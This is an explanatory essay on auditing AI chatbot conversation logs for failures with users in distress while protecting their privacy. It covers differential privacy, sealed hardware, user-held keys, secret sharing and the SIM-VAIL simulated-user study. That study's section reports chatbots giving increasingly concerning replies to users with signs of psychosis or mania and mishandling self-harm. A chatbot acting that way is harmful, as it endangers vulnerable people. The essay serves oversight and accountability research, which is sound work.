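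*Urania* (2025) offers a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy, that doesn't depend on how well a language model follows instructions. In its simplest form, the guarantee compares the same analysis with and without one user's data:

P(result with the user) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the user)

The smaller ε is, the less one person can affect the result. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. If a summary would mention suicidal thoughts with probability 10% without the invented user's conversation, including the conversation can raise that probability to at most about 11%. Software enforces this limit by adding random noise to counts and suppressing rare topics.

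Summaries can show that users increasingly discuss exhaustion from job hunting, and perhaps that replies to them tend to be too cheerful, but not what happened to one user. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio never analyses a specific person's behaviour for such research. Summaries can also miss rare failures. If 30 people received tips on covering letters after disclosing suicidal thoughts, and the minimum group size is 50, the failure may never appear.

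### Letting a program read the log

Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program running there, which an outsider can check before sending any data. Apple, Google and Meta already use protected hardware to answer AI requests privately, though Pham and colleagues note that such systems work only with certain models or providers.

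The same hardware could run an audit. The company and the auditor would agree on a program that reads the full log inside the sealed area and outputs only its findings, such as "the rule applied 3,200 times and the agent broke it 14 times". The program should first recalculate the log's fingerprint and compare it with the one lodged outside, because otherwise the company could feed it an edited log. If the program also has to assess whether replies were helpful, the auditor can't check those assessments against the conversations. Researchers have also used flaws in the hardware to extract supposedly sealed data.

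Audit findings can reveal information about individual users. If the count for a small town is 14 on Monday and 13 after a particular user closes their account, the difference reveals that the user was included in the count. Adding noise, as *Urania* does, would prevent this, but it also makes small counts unreliable. An auditor can accept 2,000 violations being reported as 2,003, but for a rule that the agent must never break, she needs to distinguish zero violations from one.

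### A copy that the company can't open

A company could also encrypt the detailed record with a key that only the user holds. The software would process the unencrypted text while producing the reply, but staff couldn't read the stored copy later. A user who complained could decrypt the record for an auditor, who would check it against the salted fingerprints in the company's chain.

That works well for one willing user but badly for population studies, since people who volunteer their records may differ from those who don't. Users also lose keys, and a violent partner may demand one. A user could show the auditor only the entries that support the complaint, though the auditor would see gaps in the chain's sequence numbers.

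If the user dies without sharing the key, nobody can open the record. A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 can divide a key among several people so that none of them can use it alone. Suppose the key is 5. The software picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x. The user gets the point (1, 8), a friend named by the user gets (2, 11), and an independent body, such as an ombudsman, gets (3, 14). Any two of them can work out the line from their points and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis. One point isn't enough, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

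After the user's death, the friend and the ombudsman could open the record together without the company's help. They could also do so while the user was alive, so the user would have to trust them not to collude.

### Auditing with simulated users

An auditor can test how a chatbot treats people in distress without reducing any real user's privacy, by posing as a distressed user or having a language model do so. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed version so far, called SIM-VAIL.

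Researchers created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. A language model played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 mental-health risks, including failure to respond properly to self-harm.

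The chatbots behaved worst with users who had signs of psychosis or mania, and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. A single-message test would miss two other effects. Overall, replies became more concerning as conversations went on, and when the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's later replies were also safer for at least five turns.

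The clinical validation offers modest support for the rating model. In 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the correlation was 0.49 between a clinician and the model, and only 0.41 between two clinicians. The model was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but this result reflects the difficulty of the judgements as much as the quality of the model.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, but a version of the same model had played the users and rated individual turns. To check for bias, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test of Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's score rose to 1.9. They point out that this is still better than the runner-up's 3.02. But they report no second test of the runner-up, whose score came from the Anthropic models, so they are comparing scores obtained with different models playing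 the users and rating the turns.

The simulated users also had instructions to provoke failures, so the scores don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. And the researchers tested the models through programming interfaces, without the memory, instructions and filters of the consumer apps. Sobowale and colleagues tested the apps directly in 2024 by posing as young people. They rated the chatbots' risk monitoring as high quality only 31 times out of 80. Their approach takes more labour, and the raters needed further training before they agreed well enough.

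Neither approach can show what happened to one person. If tests show that a chatbot answers badly in 10% of conversations like the invented one, its reply that night was probably adequate, but it may have been a bad one. That night's conversation also depended on the stored note about looking for work, which no simulated user had. Weilnhammer and colleagues say they designed SIM-VAIL to compare models, not to predict risk for individuals.

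Auditors could also use simulated users to test the log. An auditor could open ordinary accounts without telling the company, type messages she had written in advance and later ask for the records. Since she would know what she typed and saw, she could check whether the log included a score for every message and a record of every crisis panel she was shown. This would expose some of the missing entries that a hash chain can't reveal.

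### Who should read what

**The user** should be able to see the stored notes, their sources and, on request, the scores. Correcting an inference shouldn't erase the record that the agent once relied on it. If the invented user rejects "user feeling discouraged", the software should stop giving the note to the agent, but keep the old wording for a limited time where only an auditor can read it. The user should be able to attach an objection to a score but not change it, because somebody who is hiding suicidal plans might lower their own score to avoid questions.

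**Company reviewers** should start with the flagged message and the exchange around it, and give a reason before opening more. Users also need to know whether people review their conversations. The Kenyan protocol says that no human reviews the chatbot's conversations, but also that safety monitoring includes human clinical review, so a participant could easily misjudge who would see a message about self-harm.

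An outside auditor can do most of her work with scores, thresholds, actions and samples, with users identified by codes instead of names. A regulator mainly needs the auditor's findings, the rules in force and the power to order the company to open a particular conversation.

When a user dies, the family has a strong claim to know whether the system failed. They don't always need to read everything the user wrote, which the user may have wanted to keep private. An auditor could read the record and tell the family what the system detected and did. Companies could also ask users in advance who may read their conversations if they die, as some already do for email and photographs.

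Each time someone reads a log, the system should record the reader's name, the time, the reason and the parts opened. It should also record searches, which matter as much as single readings. If an employee lists all accounts with scores above 0.9, the entry should include the query and the number of results. These entries will deter misuse only if someone outside the review team checks them.

### What providers keep now

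In late 2025, the companies' own policies for personal accounts gave roughly these periods. Companies revise them often.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them; up to five years in training data if the user allows training | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Removal starts at once, except for reviewed chats |
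| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | About 30 days | Up to 72 hours |
| Exceptions | Longer for safety or legal reasons | Flagged chats up to two years, and their scores up to seven | Chats seen by human reviewers, up to three years |

Anthropic's exception is the most informative for an auditor and perhaps the most uncomfortable for a user. After the second year, the company can still keep a score marking someone's message as a violation of its rules, but not the message itself, which would show whether the score was fair. A Google user who deletes a chat can't remove the copy that a reviewer has seen, although Google says it separates those copies from the account.

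### A schedule for the invented conversation

The following schedule is a proposal, and no company is known to use it. A "case" is a complaint, a score of 0.50 or more, or a score from 0.30 to 0.49 that is selected for the one-in-ten sample.

| Field | Kept for | Who can read it | What changes the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message and reply | As long as the user keeps the chat | The user; a reviewer or auditor with a recorded reason | Deletion by the user: 30 more days |
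| Assembled input, belief state, rejected draft and reasoning text | 30 days | A reviewer or outside auditor, for a case | A case: 12 months |
| Score, threshold, option chosen and software versions | 12 months | An outside auditor, under a changing code; the user on request | A legal claim: until it ends |
| Memory note and its sources | 90 days unless the user confirms it | The user and the agent | A correction: the agent loses access, and an auditor keeps it for 12 months |
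| Sealed copy of the full record | 12 months, only if the user agreed | Holders of any two of the three key shares | Withdrawal of consent: deleted at once |
| Record of who read what | Three years | The user, the auditor and the regulator | An investigation: until it ends |

If the user asks for erasure, the company should delete the first four rows early unless a legal duty or claim prevents it.

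The invented message scored 0.41, so it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a case that night. Suppose the sample misses it and the user's family complains four months later. The auditor can see the score, the threshold and the option chosen, and she can read the chat if the user kept it. The rejected draft, which recommended a break from job applications, is gone unless the user agreed to a sealed copy. Without that copy, she can find out why the software gave the message no special handling, but not that the chatbot's first draft missed the danger.

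Keeping the second row for six months instead of 30 days would have preserved that draft. It would also have preserved the agent's reasoning text and belief states about everyone else who wrote something gloomy that week, even though most of them were probably just tired.
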